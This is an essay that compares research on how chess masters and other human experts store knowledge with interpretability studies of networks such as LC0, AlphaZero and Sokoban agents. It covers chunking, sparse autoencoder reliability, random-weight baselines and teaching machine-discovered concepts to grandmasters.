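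Still, the preference for safety does cause many failures, and the training goal didn't require it. LC0 learns to match the results of a search program. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Most likely, safe moves are usually good in the games LC0 learned from, and the final layer applies this preference where it doesn't fit. That layer also adds about 600 Elo points in ordinary play, so the missed sacrifices are a minor drawback of something useful. The mate in one that Lin and colleagues examined may be a related failure, since LC0 again represented much of the winning pattern but preferred another move.

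### A familiar solution that hides a better one

A familiar solution can also keep people from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013, *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess*). Gobet and Charness report an early example from Saariluoma, who found that strong players tended to choose stereotyped solutions to tactical problems and missed shorter, less typical ones.

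Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet measured the effect in experiments published in 2008. They gave players a position with both a well-known smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three, and asked for the shortest win. A matching position was changed slightly so that only the shorter mate worked. The familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations, or some 600 rating points, weaker. The strongest players were the least susceptible.

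After finding the smothered mate, players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they had already found. This suggests that the familiar pattern kept drawing their attention to those squares, so they never gathered the information that would have revealed the shorter mate.

LC0's override resembles this in that a habit that usually works prevails over a better move in an unusual position. But the players failed to find the better solution, while LC0 represents it and then gives another move a higher score. The players' habit is also more specific than LC0's. The smothered mate is a pattern with moves attached, much like a chunk, and it includes a queen sacrifice, while LC0's preference for safety applies to many kinds of position. The human effect is therefore evidence for stored patterns, while the override is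 better evidence for graded general variables such as king safety.

Researchers could test the similarity by giving LC0 the same pairs of positions. If the probability of the shorter mate rose when the smothered mate became impossible, they could use patching to see whether LC0 had failed to represent the shorter line or had represented it but ranked the longer one higher. A failure to represent the shorter line would be much closer to what happens in people. Researchers would have to account for LC0 having learned to win but not to win quickly, since its training may have done little to make it favour a three-move mate over a five-move one.

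### Plans in Sokoban networks

Researchers have described the format of a plan most fully in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and reward, without a built-in model of what its actions do. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each step.

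Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. A probe given only that square's activations did nearly as well as one also given those of the neighbouring squares, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When they plotted these predictions during a run, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. If a route proved impossible, the network replaced it with another.

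Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler way to read such plans in a network of the same design. Each layer has 32 channels, each with one number per square. Many channels stand for a direction. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two. When two boxes will cross the same square at different times, separate long-term channels hold the later move until the first box has passed.

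Of the 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the route. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed what these channels had stored from one step to the next, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 route channels chosen at random. They could make the agent take a different step in 88.1% of cases by changing the channels for box and agent movement.

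The network's weights contain part of a general rule for extending a route. An active "right" channel on one square activates the same channel on the next square to the right, and a matching set of weights works backward from the target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it. When two routes compete for a box, the more active one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, which enabled the network, trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle that it could not have solved from a store of memorised routes.

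The network represents the direction of a future push as a variable that researchers can read for each square. But not every regularity in its behaviour has its own variable. The network tends to choose shorter routes, as if it compared their lengths, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the route channels do not record length. The network usually chooses a short route because that route is the first to connect the box to the target.

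### Stored patterns and computed variables

Sokoban favours computed variables more than chess does, because its movement rules are simple and local, new puzzles demand new routes, and the network can run the same layers again at every step. LC0 has to finish in one pass and meets the same kinds of position many times. The best-supported account is therefore that LC0 has many narrow detectors for tactical relations, computes the squares of a few future moves in difficult positions, and uses general preferences to help decide between candidate moves. How much each part contributes in ordinary positions is unknown, because the studies of look-ahead used puzzles selected because they seemed to require it.

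This mixture broadly resembles the human one, since experts also use familiar patterns to choose which moves to examine. But people examine positions one after another and can return to a line, while LC0 handles several lines within a single pass. Researchers have found that LC0 represents the squares of future moves and some of the moves' consequences, but the evidence doesn't show that it builds a complete picture of a future position, as a human player does.

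Features for computed variables are harder to name. Raters usually compare a feature with the pieces on the board, but in Jenner and colleagues' example, h4 matters because a rook will arrive there two moves later. A feature that represents such squares could seem to have no pattern, or match a simple description only occasionally, even if "where the decisive piece will land" described it exactly. Researchers could check for this by comparing the squares where each feature is active with a chess engine's best line, as well as with the current position.

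## How the measuring method shapes the units found

Nobody can observe a stored unit directly, so psychologists infer chunks from the timing and order in which players put pieces on a board, and interpretability researchers infer features from dictionaries they train on a network's activations. In both fields, changing the method can double the size of the units or replace most of them, so a finding about how large or narrow the units are may partly reflect the method.

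### The two-second rule

Chase and Simon derived the two-second rule from a second task, in which players copied a position that stayed available on another board. They assumed a player takes in one chunk per glance. Players usually placed pieces from the same glance within two seconds of each other, and usually took longer between pieces when they looked back at the position. They then applied the same limit to the recall task, where there are no glances to count.

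Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, repeated both tasks with 26 players on a computer. After they subtracted the time needed to move the mouse, 79.5% of the intervals within a glance were under two seconds, compared with 1.1% of the intervals that included a new glance. The two-second limit separates the two kinds of interval well, but it splits about a fifth of the pairs of pieces from the same glance. If each of the five intervals in a six-piece chunk independently had a 79.5% chance of being short enough, the rule would leave the chunk whole only about 32% of the time (0.795⁵ ≈ 0.32). Some of the long intervals may be real boundaries between chunks, however, because strong players often studied the position for dozens of seconds and could have taken in several chunks.

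Chase and Simon also counted five relations between successive pieces: attack, defence, closeness, same colour and same type. Pieces within a chunk shared more of them than pieces on either side of a boundary. When Gobet and Simon assigned two successive pieces to the same chunk if they shared at least two relations, the result agreed with the two-second rule for 74% of placements in recalled game positions. That is fairly good evidence that the boundaries are real. But attack and defence did not help to predict the intervals within chunks. The best formula, in seconds, was

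interval = 1.754 − 0.266 (same type) − 0.287 (same colour) − 0.180 (close together).

It predicts about 1.02 seconds between two neighbouring white pawns and 1.75 seconds between two pieces with nothing in common. Gobet and Simon reply that attacks and defences are rare, and that colour, type and closeness also matter in chess. But someone who had never played chess could also see colour, type and closeness.

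### The same players on a board and on a screen

The largest chunk that Chase and Simon's master recalled in a position typically had five pieces. For Gobet and Simon's five masters, the largest chunk averaged 16.8 pieces. The limit on how many pieces a hand can hold could explain the difference, but the two studies also tested different people.

Gobet and Clarkson settled this by testing the same players with both methods. The masters' largest recalled chunks averaged 7.5 pieces on a physical board and 14.8 on a screen. The apparent units nearly doubled in size, even though the players recalled the same share of the pieces either way.

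The number of chunks changed too. Masters recalled 4.5 chunks per game position on the board, but all groups recalled fewer than three on the screen. Gobet and Clarkson conclude that short-term memory holds far fewer than the seven chunks of the original theory, and that even CHREST's three may be too many, since most of their estimates were close to two. These estimates also depend on their choice not to count pieces that players placed singly. The choice was reasonable, since 15 of the 21 such pieces in random positions on the screen were wrong. But in Gobet and Simon's similar experiment, counting single pieces as chunks brings the total for game positions to four, so "two to four" is a safer estimate than "two".

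Players marked smaller groups when asked directly. Gobet and Clarkson had them draw rings around pieces that belonged together, and the groups in game positions averaged 3.9 pieces, compared with 9.8 for the chunks from the copying task. Stronger players did not draw larger groups. The rings are poor evidence about memory because players interpreted the instructions very differently and many had lost interest by then.

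### Repeated recall and people who cannot play

Gong and colleagues identified chunks by repetition instead of timing. They compared 25 rated players, with ratings from 411 to 2166, with 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. Each person saw a position for five seconds and rebuilt it, then repeated this four more times with the same position. A group of pieces counted as a chunk if the person placed them together on both the first and second attempts, in any order, with no other piece in between. A single piece also counted if the person put it on the same square both times.

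In one case, a person rebuilt the same group of six pieces around a castled king in the same order on both attempts. The two-second rule split this group into three chunks, the largest with four pieces, because the person took more than two seconds to place the black rook and the black king. On another position, both methods found the same chunk of four black pawns.

To compare the methods, Gong and colleagues tested how well the number of chunks and the size of the largest chunk in one game position predicted how many pieces the same person recalled from another. The measures from the two-second rule explained 15% of the variation in recall, and those from repeated recall explained 61%. Both sets together explained 62%, so the two-second rule added almost nothing. Among rated players alone, the two methods explained 17% and 57%.

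Part of this advantage may come from the method itself. A person who remembers many pieces will place many of them again on the second attempt, which raises the number of chunks. The second look also lets people form new groups, and Gong and colleagues accept that their method doesn't show whether a group was in memory before the experiment. Although repeated recall is clearly the better predictor of how much someone will remember, it isn't necessarily a better measure of stored patterns.

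The comparison with non-players is more important for the question of what chunks contain.

| Game positions | Rated players | Non-players |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chunks | 2.74 | 1.02 |
| Pieces in the largest chunk | 4.56 | 2.60 |
| Relations between successive pieces in a chunk | 2.81 | 2.66 |
| Attack and defence relations only | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Chunks rebuilt in a different order | 82% | 33% |

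Non-players' groups had nearly as many internal relations as players' chunks, and the difference was not statistically reliable. Chase and Simon had treated the many relations within chunks as a sign of chess knowledge, but two adjacent white pawns already share three, and people can group them without knowing chess. A unit can therefore look meaningful to an observer who knows chess even though the person who produced it has no expertise.

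Attack and defence relations did separate the groups. The non-players' 0.23 is a useful baseline because people who don't know how the pieces move can't have been looking for attacks. They probably grouped neighbouring pieces, some of which happened to defend each other. Up to half of the players' 0.47 could have the same cause. Among the rated players, these relations didn't reliably increase with rating, but the size of the largest chunk did (a correlation of 0.60 with age held constant). The study had no masters and only two game positions at this viewing time, so it could easily have missed a difference between good and very good players.

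### Interpretable features in untrained networks

A network with random weights can serve the same purpose as Gong and colleagues' non-players, because it receives the same input as a trained network but has learned nothing from it.

Researchers often use an automated score to measure how interpretable a feature is. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that a language model writes a description of the feature from examples, then uses the description to predict which new texts activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied this kind of score to a network designed so that only some of its neurons are active at a time. For each of 100 neurons, the language model judged 20 new texts, half of which activated the neuron. The average score was 0.866, compared with 0.565 for an ordinary dense network and 0.5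 for guessing. These neurons are easier to describe, but neither comparison shows how much of the score is due to what the network learned.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sparse autoencoders trained on open Pythia language models, which had 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model was given texts with certain words marked and judged whether the marks matched the feature's description. Features from the trained and random versions of the largest model scored about the same. The random versions scored relatively low only in the smaller models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, which removed the information that two occurrences were the same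 word. Scores then fell to near chance.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still responds consistently to each word, so a dictionary can contain an easily described feature for "Tuesday" even though the network has learned nothing about weekdays. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different words. This spread increased from layer to layer in the trained models, as it should if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in the random ones because most features responded to only one word or a few. Like the relations between pieces in the chess study, the interpretability score mostly reflected regularities visible in the input, so researchers needed a more specific measure to detect what training had added.

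This doesn't mean that features in trained models are artefacts. Heap and colleagues call the usual scores useful but insufficient, and recommend using random baselines routinely. The problem may also be smaller in chess. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen and others in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may be less rare in the data than specific words are in language.

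For LC0, a random baseline would matter most for the simplest features. A dictionary trained on a copy of LC0 with random weights would probably also contain a detector for an opponent's knight, because the input already marks each knight. It would be much less likely to contain a detector for skewers.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Two dictionaries trained on the same network can contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of a Pythia model. They used the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They then paired features across the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder directions, which detect features, and once by decoder directions, which reconstruct the layer's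 activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865, while its closest partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words and scored 0.56. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

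Larger dictionaries overlapped less, as did those that allowed more features to be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap. An older type of sparse autoencoder, which penalises activity instead of keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, gave more stable results. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space rather than a list of the features a network uses.

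Interpretability scores don't help researchers choose the right dictionary size either. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that scores stayed high across sizes, even for dictionaries with fewer entries than the layer had dimensions. So even if LC0's skewer detector scores high, it could still be narrow because of feature splitting.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply so far to Paulo and Belrose in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in an independently trained dictionary. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. But together they described regions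 of the activation space that did reappear from run to run, even though each dictionary divided those regions differently.

For example, suppose a network uses a plane to represent a property with two dimensions. One dictionary might describe the plane with two perpendicular directions, and another might use the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. The best matches then have a cosine similarity of 0.71, barely enough to count as shared, although the planes are identical. In a four-dimensional space, two equally good sets of perpendicular directions can differ so much that no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other. Paulo and Belrose's method would count none of these features as shared, even though both dictionaries span the same space.

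Gerasimov and colleagues' result makes the instability less worrying for common patterns, but it offers less reassurance about chunks. A rare chunk adds little to average performance, so its feature could look much like an unstable one. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ablate the feature in the few positions where it is active and check whether independent dictionaries also contain it.

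### Chunking as an interpretability method

Wu and colleagues apply the idea of chunking directly to a network's activations. If their reflection hypothesis is right and a network's activity mirrors regularities in its training data, researchers can look for states of activity that keep recurring. Wu and colleagues define a chunk by a group of neurons *C* and the group's typical activity *m*. The network is in that chunk whenever its activity *h* satisfies

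‖*h*(*C*) − *m*‖² / *d* ≤ Δ,

where *d* is the number of neurons in the layer and Δ is the largest deviation allowed. A chunk in this sense is a ball around a typical state, not a direction like most features.

Three proposed methods find chunks in different ways. Discrete sequence chunking, which suits small networks, sorts each neuron's activity into a few levels, writes every state as a string of digits, and repeatedly merges strings that often follow each other. In population averaging, the researcher chooses a concept, such as the word "cheese", averages the activity over all its occurrences, and keeps the neurons that stay close to their average. Unsupervised chunk discovery needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of typical states by adjusting the entries so that each observed state is as similar as possible to its nearest entry.

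In Wu and colleagues' 12-neuron network for letter sequences containing ABCD, the strings of digits were enough to identify the current letter perfectly in new sequences. The researchers also trained networks on the words AB, ABCD and CDAB, which require different predictions after CD depending on the context. The trained networks had more distinct states than untrained ones, which they would need to tell these contexts apart. But the untrained networks also had recurring states, and their activity was even more regular than that of the trained networks, so the additional states are evidence of learning but recurrence alone is not.

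Wu and colleagues also tested whether a network could reuse parts of words it knew. After training on ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, the network had to learn the new word ABCDLMN. Whenever it reached D, the researchers replaced its state with the one that normally leads to L. The altered network predicted the new sequence more accurately than an unaltered one. This confirms that the states control the predictions, but the researchers supplied the link between D and L, so it doesn't show that the network can combine chunks on its own.

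In Llama 3 8B, population averaging detected the words "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" in a new text with few false alarms, and it outperformed individual features from a sparse autoencoder. The comparison favours population averaging because it can use a whole group of neurons, while the autoencoder features were tested individually. The new text and the original one were both about cheesecake, so the test did not show whether the method works on other subjects. Across 100 common words, the method worked less well for prepositions than for words with specific meanings, perhaps because the network represents a preposition differently in different contexts. Setting the chosen neurons to their average activation for "cheese" made the model more likely to write about cheese, and setting them to zero could make it avoid the word. This is causal evidence that the group represents the concept,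 though zeroing the neurons also removes anything else they represent.

Wu and colleagues report that population averaging can also detect a story's structure. They used 20 stories in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. The resulting chunk was active at the ends of sentences in new stories of this kind but not in other stories. But in their published examples, only the stories with this structure mention a shop and a purchase, so the chunk could reflect that vocabulary instead of the order of events.

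The unsupervised method learned 2,000 typical states for each layer of Llama from Jane Austen's *Emma*. Some of these corresponded closely to parts of speech, such as possessive nouns. But the method matches each state of a layer to a single typical state, and in the tenth layer the average similarity was only about 0.5. If a layer represents many features at once through superposition, one typical state will either mix them together or leave most of them out.

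These results don't show that language models store knowledge in units like a chess player's chunks. Wu and colleagues compared only the small recurrent networks with untrained ones, and Heap and colleagues' results suggest that a language model with random weights might also pass some of the tests for individual words.

### Controls for both fields

Studies of chess memory should include people who can't play and record both the timing and the repetition of placements. To test whether a player knew a group of pieces before the experiment, researchers could later show the same pieces in a new position. A player who already knew the group should place its pieces together on the first attempt in both positions, while a player who learned it during the experiment should do so only in the second.

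Researchers could train dictionaries on a copy of LC0 with random weights, then have raters judge a mix of features from the copy and the real network without knowing which are which. They could also train dictionaries of several sizes. If the skewer detector's closest match in a dictionary twice as large had a recall of about 6%, down from 11.6%, and recall kept falling as dictionaries grew, the detector's narrowness would mostly come from the method. If recall stayed near 11.6% across sizes and random seeds, the narrowness would more likely come from LC0 itself.

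Rebuilding a position or a layer's activations also differs from choosing a good move. Gong and colleagues suggest asking players to choose a move before testing their memory, because the pieces they then recall together might be the ones that mattered for the move. Researchers could similarly train dictionaries to preserve LC0's choice of move as well as its activations, then check whether the same features appear.

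## Whether stored expertise can be put in human terms

A feature can pass every methodological check and still have no name. Researchers can ask of a human expert whether the expert can put the knowledge into words, whether an observer can name what the expert responds to, and whether another person can learn it. The answers often differ. Only the second and third questions apply to chess networks, because they produce only moves and evaluations.

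### Experts who cannot explain their decisions

De Groot distinguished knowledge that a player can put into words from intuitive experience that the player can't. A master can explain that rooks belong on open files, but may be unable to explain why a particular sacrifice looked worth examining. Chunking theory can account for this, because a recognised pattern brings a move to mind without any record of the tests that led to it.

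Engineers had the same difficulty in the 1970s and 1980s when they built expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from specialists. Interviewing the specialists slowed the work, and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, called it a bottleneck. Specialists often gave rules that did not reproduce their own decisions, so engineers had to show them the program's mistakes and ask what was missing.

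The British military had a similar problem in 1940, when it needed many people who could tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that skilled aircraft spotters already existed, but they did not know how they had learned the skill or how to teach it. The training centres had to develop their methods partly by trial and error.

These experts may have used no separable cues, or they may have used cues without noticing. Horsey argues for unnoticed cues and cites reading as evidence. Most people feel that they recognise a printed word as a whole. But when experimenters asked "Is it a flower?" and showed the word "rows", people often said yes, which suggests that they had converted the letters into sounds and confused the word with "rose". Bird-watchers also report recognising a bird by its overall look, which they call its "jizz". A crowd once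 gathered to see a wader with an unfamiliar jizz, and it turned out to be a common species that had lost its tail. The bird-watchers may have been relying on separate cues, including the tail, but they could also have been comparing the bird with a stored pattern of the whole species, which wouldn't match a bird without a tail. The reading experiments are better evidence, though only by analogy, since birds aren't already divided into parts the way words are divided into letters.

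### A one-minute lesson in chick sexing

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them. A chick sexer opens a day-old chick's vent and looks for about half a second at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professionals, who reported a best accuracy averaging 99.4% at about 960 birds an hour. They had learned by sorting live birds that an expert then checked, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram. Sexers often can't explain why they made a decision. Horsey quotes one as saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

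Biederman and Shiffrar found a rule for sexing chicks by analyzing an expert's judgments. They asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the important region in 18 photographs. When they compared the circled regions, they saw that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they drew the two shapes. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they had put some of the knowledge into words.

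To test the rule, they showed the 18 photographs to 36 students and staff from two universities who knew nothing about chick sexing. Everyone judged the photographs twice, in different orders and without feedback. Between the two rounds, the group from one university spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and which shapes to look for.

| Group | First test | Second test |
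|---|---|---|
| Novices given the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices not given the sheet | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

The novices also began to make mistakes on the same photographs as the professionals. Across the photographs, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 before the lesson to 0.82 after it. Biederman and Shiffrar conclude that much of what the professionals had learned to see in these pictures was one contrast in shape.

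The lesson did not turn novices into experts, even though they scored higher than the professionals. The photographs came from articles on unusual types, and professionals usually have a live chick, whose bead they can press to bring out its shape. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the photographs by how common each type is, the professionals' score rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%, both far below 99.4%. The researchers also found the rule in the same 18 photographs they used for the test, so the result doesn't show how well the rule works on new chicks. Some of the agreement in mistakes came from the pictures themselves. In one, a concave bead looked convex, and all five professionals got it wrong.

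The interviews suggest that the rule covers only part of the skill. The sexers estimated that it took them about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, but two to six years to reach their best. Several said they spent the extra time learning rare "types". One put the number of types at 45 for each sex, and another had heard that there were more than 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers match chicks to these stored types when the usual contrast isn't visible.

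Chick sexing therefore probably relies on one simple variable for most cases and a large store of exceptions for the rest. People who can't explain their skill may still depend mainly on something an observer can name. If a network stored its knowledge this way, a researcher who found the variable could predict most of the network's decisions without finding most of its features.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

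*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) was the first large test in chess of whether observers can name what a network has learned. AlphaZero was a demanding case because it was trained without human games, so it could not have copied human concepts from its data. The researchers used concepts that a program can compute from a position. Some came from Stockfish 8's evaluation function, such as king safety and mobility. The researchers wrote 116 others themselves, such as whether a pawn is pinned to the king.

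For every concept, they trained a separate probe on each layer at many points during AlphaZero's training. For a concept with graded values, the probe's prediction was

*ĉ* = *w* · *z* + *b*,

where *z* stands for the layer's activations and *w* and *b* are learned. A penalty kept most of the weights in *w* at zero, so the probe had to rely on a small part of the layer. Each probe learned from 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games, and the researchers tested it on about 30,000 others. They ran the same test on the raw board and on an untrained network, two controls that many later studies lack.

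Many concepts were much easier to read from the trained network than from either control. By layer 10, a probe could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes also did well at detecting whether the player was in check, could capture the opponent's queen, or faced a threat of mate in one. Accuracy for many concepts began to climb after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In the finished network, accuracy typically rose through the first ten layers and then levelled off.

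McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation from human concepts. When they used only the difference between the two players' counts of each kind of piece, the fitted weights approached the values that chess teachers give the pieces. With broader concepts, material mattered early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero without having seen the other results. He judged that it learned the value of material first and then improved most in king safety.

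Other concepts were hard to find. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the study, reports that probes did poorly on the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop. This is the "bad bishop" concept, which critics of template theory had offered as an example of general chess knowledge. AlphaZero may not represent it, or the penalty on the probes' weights may have hidden it, because information about pawns is usually spread over many squares.

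Some concepts, including threats and the difference in material, also became harder to read in later layers. McGrath and colleagues then split the activations into parts without choosing concepts first, and they could not explain most of the parts from later layers. Their list of concepts therefore mostly describes the first half of the network.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, a probe for king safety might respond to the number of pieces near the king. Testing it on new positions doesn't solve the problem if king safety and the number of nearby pieces are correlated there too. Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from concepts such as material has the same weakness. The side with more material usually wins, so material would predict an accurate evaluation even if the network computed it another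 way.

The usual way to test whether a network uses a concept is to change only that concept and see what follows, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. In an example from McGrath and colleagues, a queen shields its king from attack, so moving the queen out of danger would also put the king in check. Researchers could alter the network's activations instead, but that might put it in a state that no real position produces. Lin and colleagues and Jenner and colleagues later altered activations in LC0, so there is better evidence that LC0 uses features such as a bishop's control of a square than that AlphaZero uses king safety.

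A human name can fit a network's variable closely and still be systematically wrong, and a probe's mistakes can show this. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 where the probe's estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, typically halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search will complete the exchange, while AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle. AlphaZero's network had apparently learned a related quantity that suited its own search better.

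### Teaching grandmasters unfamiliar ideas

Probes can find only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these probably depend on something it learned late. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a worse line that it had considered. They treated a concept as a direction *v* in a layer's activations and found it by solving

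minimise Σ |*vᵢ*|, subject to *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the better and the worse line. (The inequality needs a small margin in practice, because otherwise *v* = 0 would satisfy it.) The solution is a direction that uses few neurons and separates a good plan from a worse one. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality runs the other way.

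The researchers then filtered the candidates with two tests. The first was whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second test was whether the concept was novel. A concept passed if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction better than activations from grandmasters' games could. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 passed both tests.

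"Novel" here means rare in human games, not necessarily unknown to people. A grandmaster might understand a plan well but seldom get the chance to play it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find AlphaZero's move in puzzles based on these concepts. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new ones. They received only positions and moves, with no names or explanations for the concepts.

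| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because scores changed by whole puzzles and the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these rises and falls. The average gain could still be significant, but ignoring the size of the changes, a split at least as uneven as eight rises to two falls would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

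The larger problem is that no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison, although the student network had such a control. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may simply have encouraged players to look for strange moves. They call the study a proof of concept, which is fair because the results make it plausible that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples, but not that each grandmaster acquired the specific concept.

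Naming what the grandmasters had learned was harder. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The researchers describe the shared idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals. That description would fit many good moves, and they concede that what the examples have in common may not be clear. To clarify the concept, they mapped how it relates to named concepts and found, for instance, a positive link with White's control of space.

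The chick sexers' rule was easy to state once someone had found it, and people could learn it from a sheet of paper. But people seem to have learned AlphaZero's concepts before there was any usable description of them, much as a chess student does by working through puzzles on a theme.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues point out that describing a new concept in ordinary language makes it sound like an old one, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed coining such terms for concepts that people and language models don't share. They add each new word to a model's vocabulary, then use examples of the concept to train only the numbers that represent the word. In their first tests, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied.

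In follow-up work, they and a colleague asked models to explain the new words, then tested each explanation by putting it in a prompt in place of the word. Some explanations contained terms that looked unrelated to a human reader but affected the model much as the new word did, so an explanation shouldn't be judged by how sensible it sounds. The experiments used concepts people already understand, such as length and flattery, so they mainly show that a word can control a model, not that it can teach a person something only the model had learned.

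A new word can also be useful without explaining anything. "Jizz" lets bird-watchers talk about an impression they can't break down, though they generally still want more objective confirmation. Researchers could measure what a name adds by teaching AlphaZero's concepts to two groups of strong players. Both groups would study the same positions, but only one would see labels showing which positions belong together. If the labels helped, a new term would be worth having even before anyone could define it.

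### Capable models with less legible features

If better networks learn more human concepts, their features should be easier to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with six networks that process images. Two were trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks. The researchers extracted features with sparse autoencoders and showed people images that strongly activated each feature, with the active regions marked. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 people.

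All four foundation models scored lower than the label-trained network of the same size. On the clicking task, where guessing would score 50, that network scored 86 and the foundation models scored between 71 and 80. Across the six networks, clicking scores had no significant correlation with performance at classifying images (−0.48), dividing them into regions (−0.54) or grouping the parts of an object (0.12). Scores for the written descriptions gave the same result.

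Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. But they tested only six networks, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in size to be significant, and a moderate trade-off could easily go undetected. The results count against the hope that features become clearer as networks improve, but they don't establish that capability and interpretability are unrelated.

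Two other properties did predict interpretability. Features were easier to understand if they were active in a small part of the image (a correlation of 0.91 with clicking scores). They were also easier to understand in networks that matched people's judgments of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass (0.84). People's confidence was a poor guide, since they felt surest about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score.

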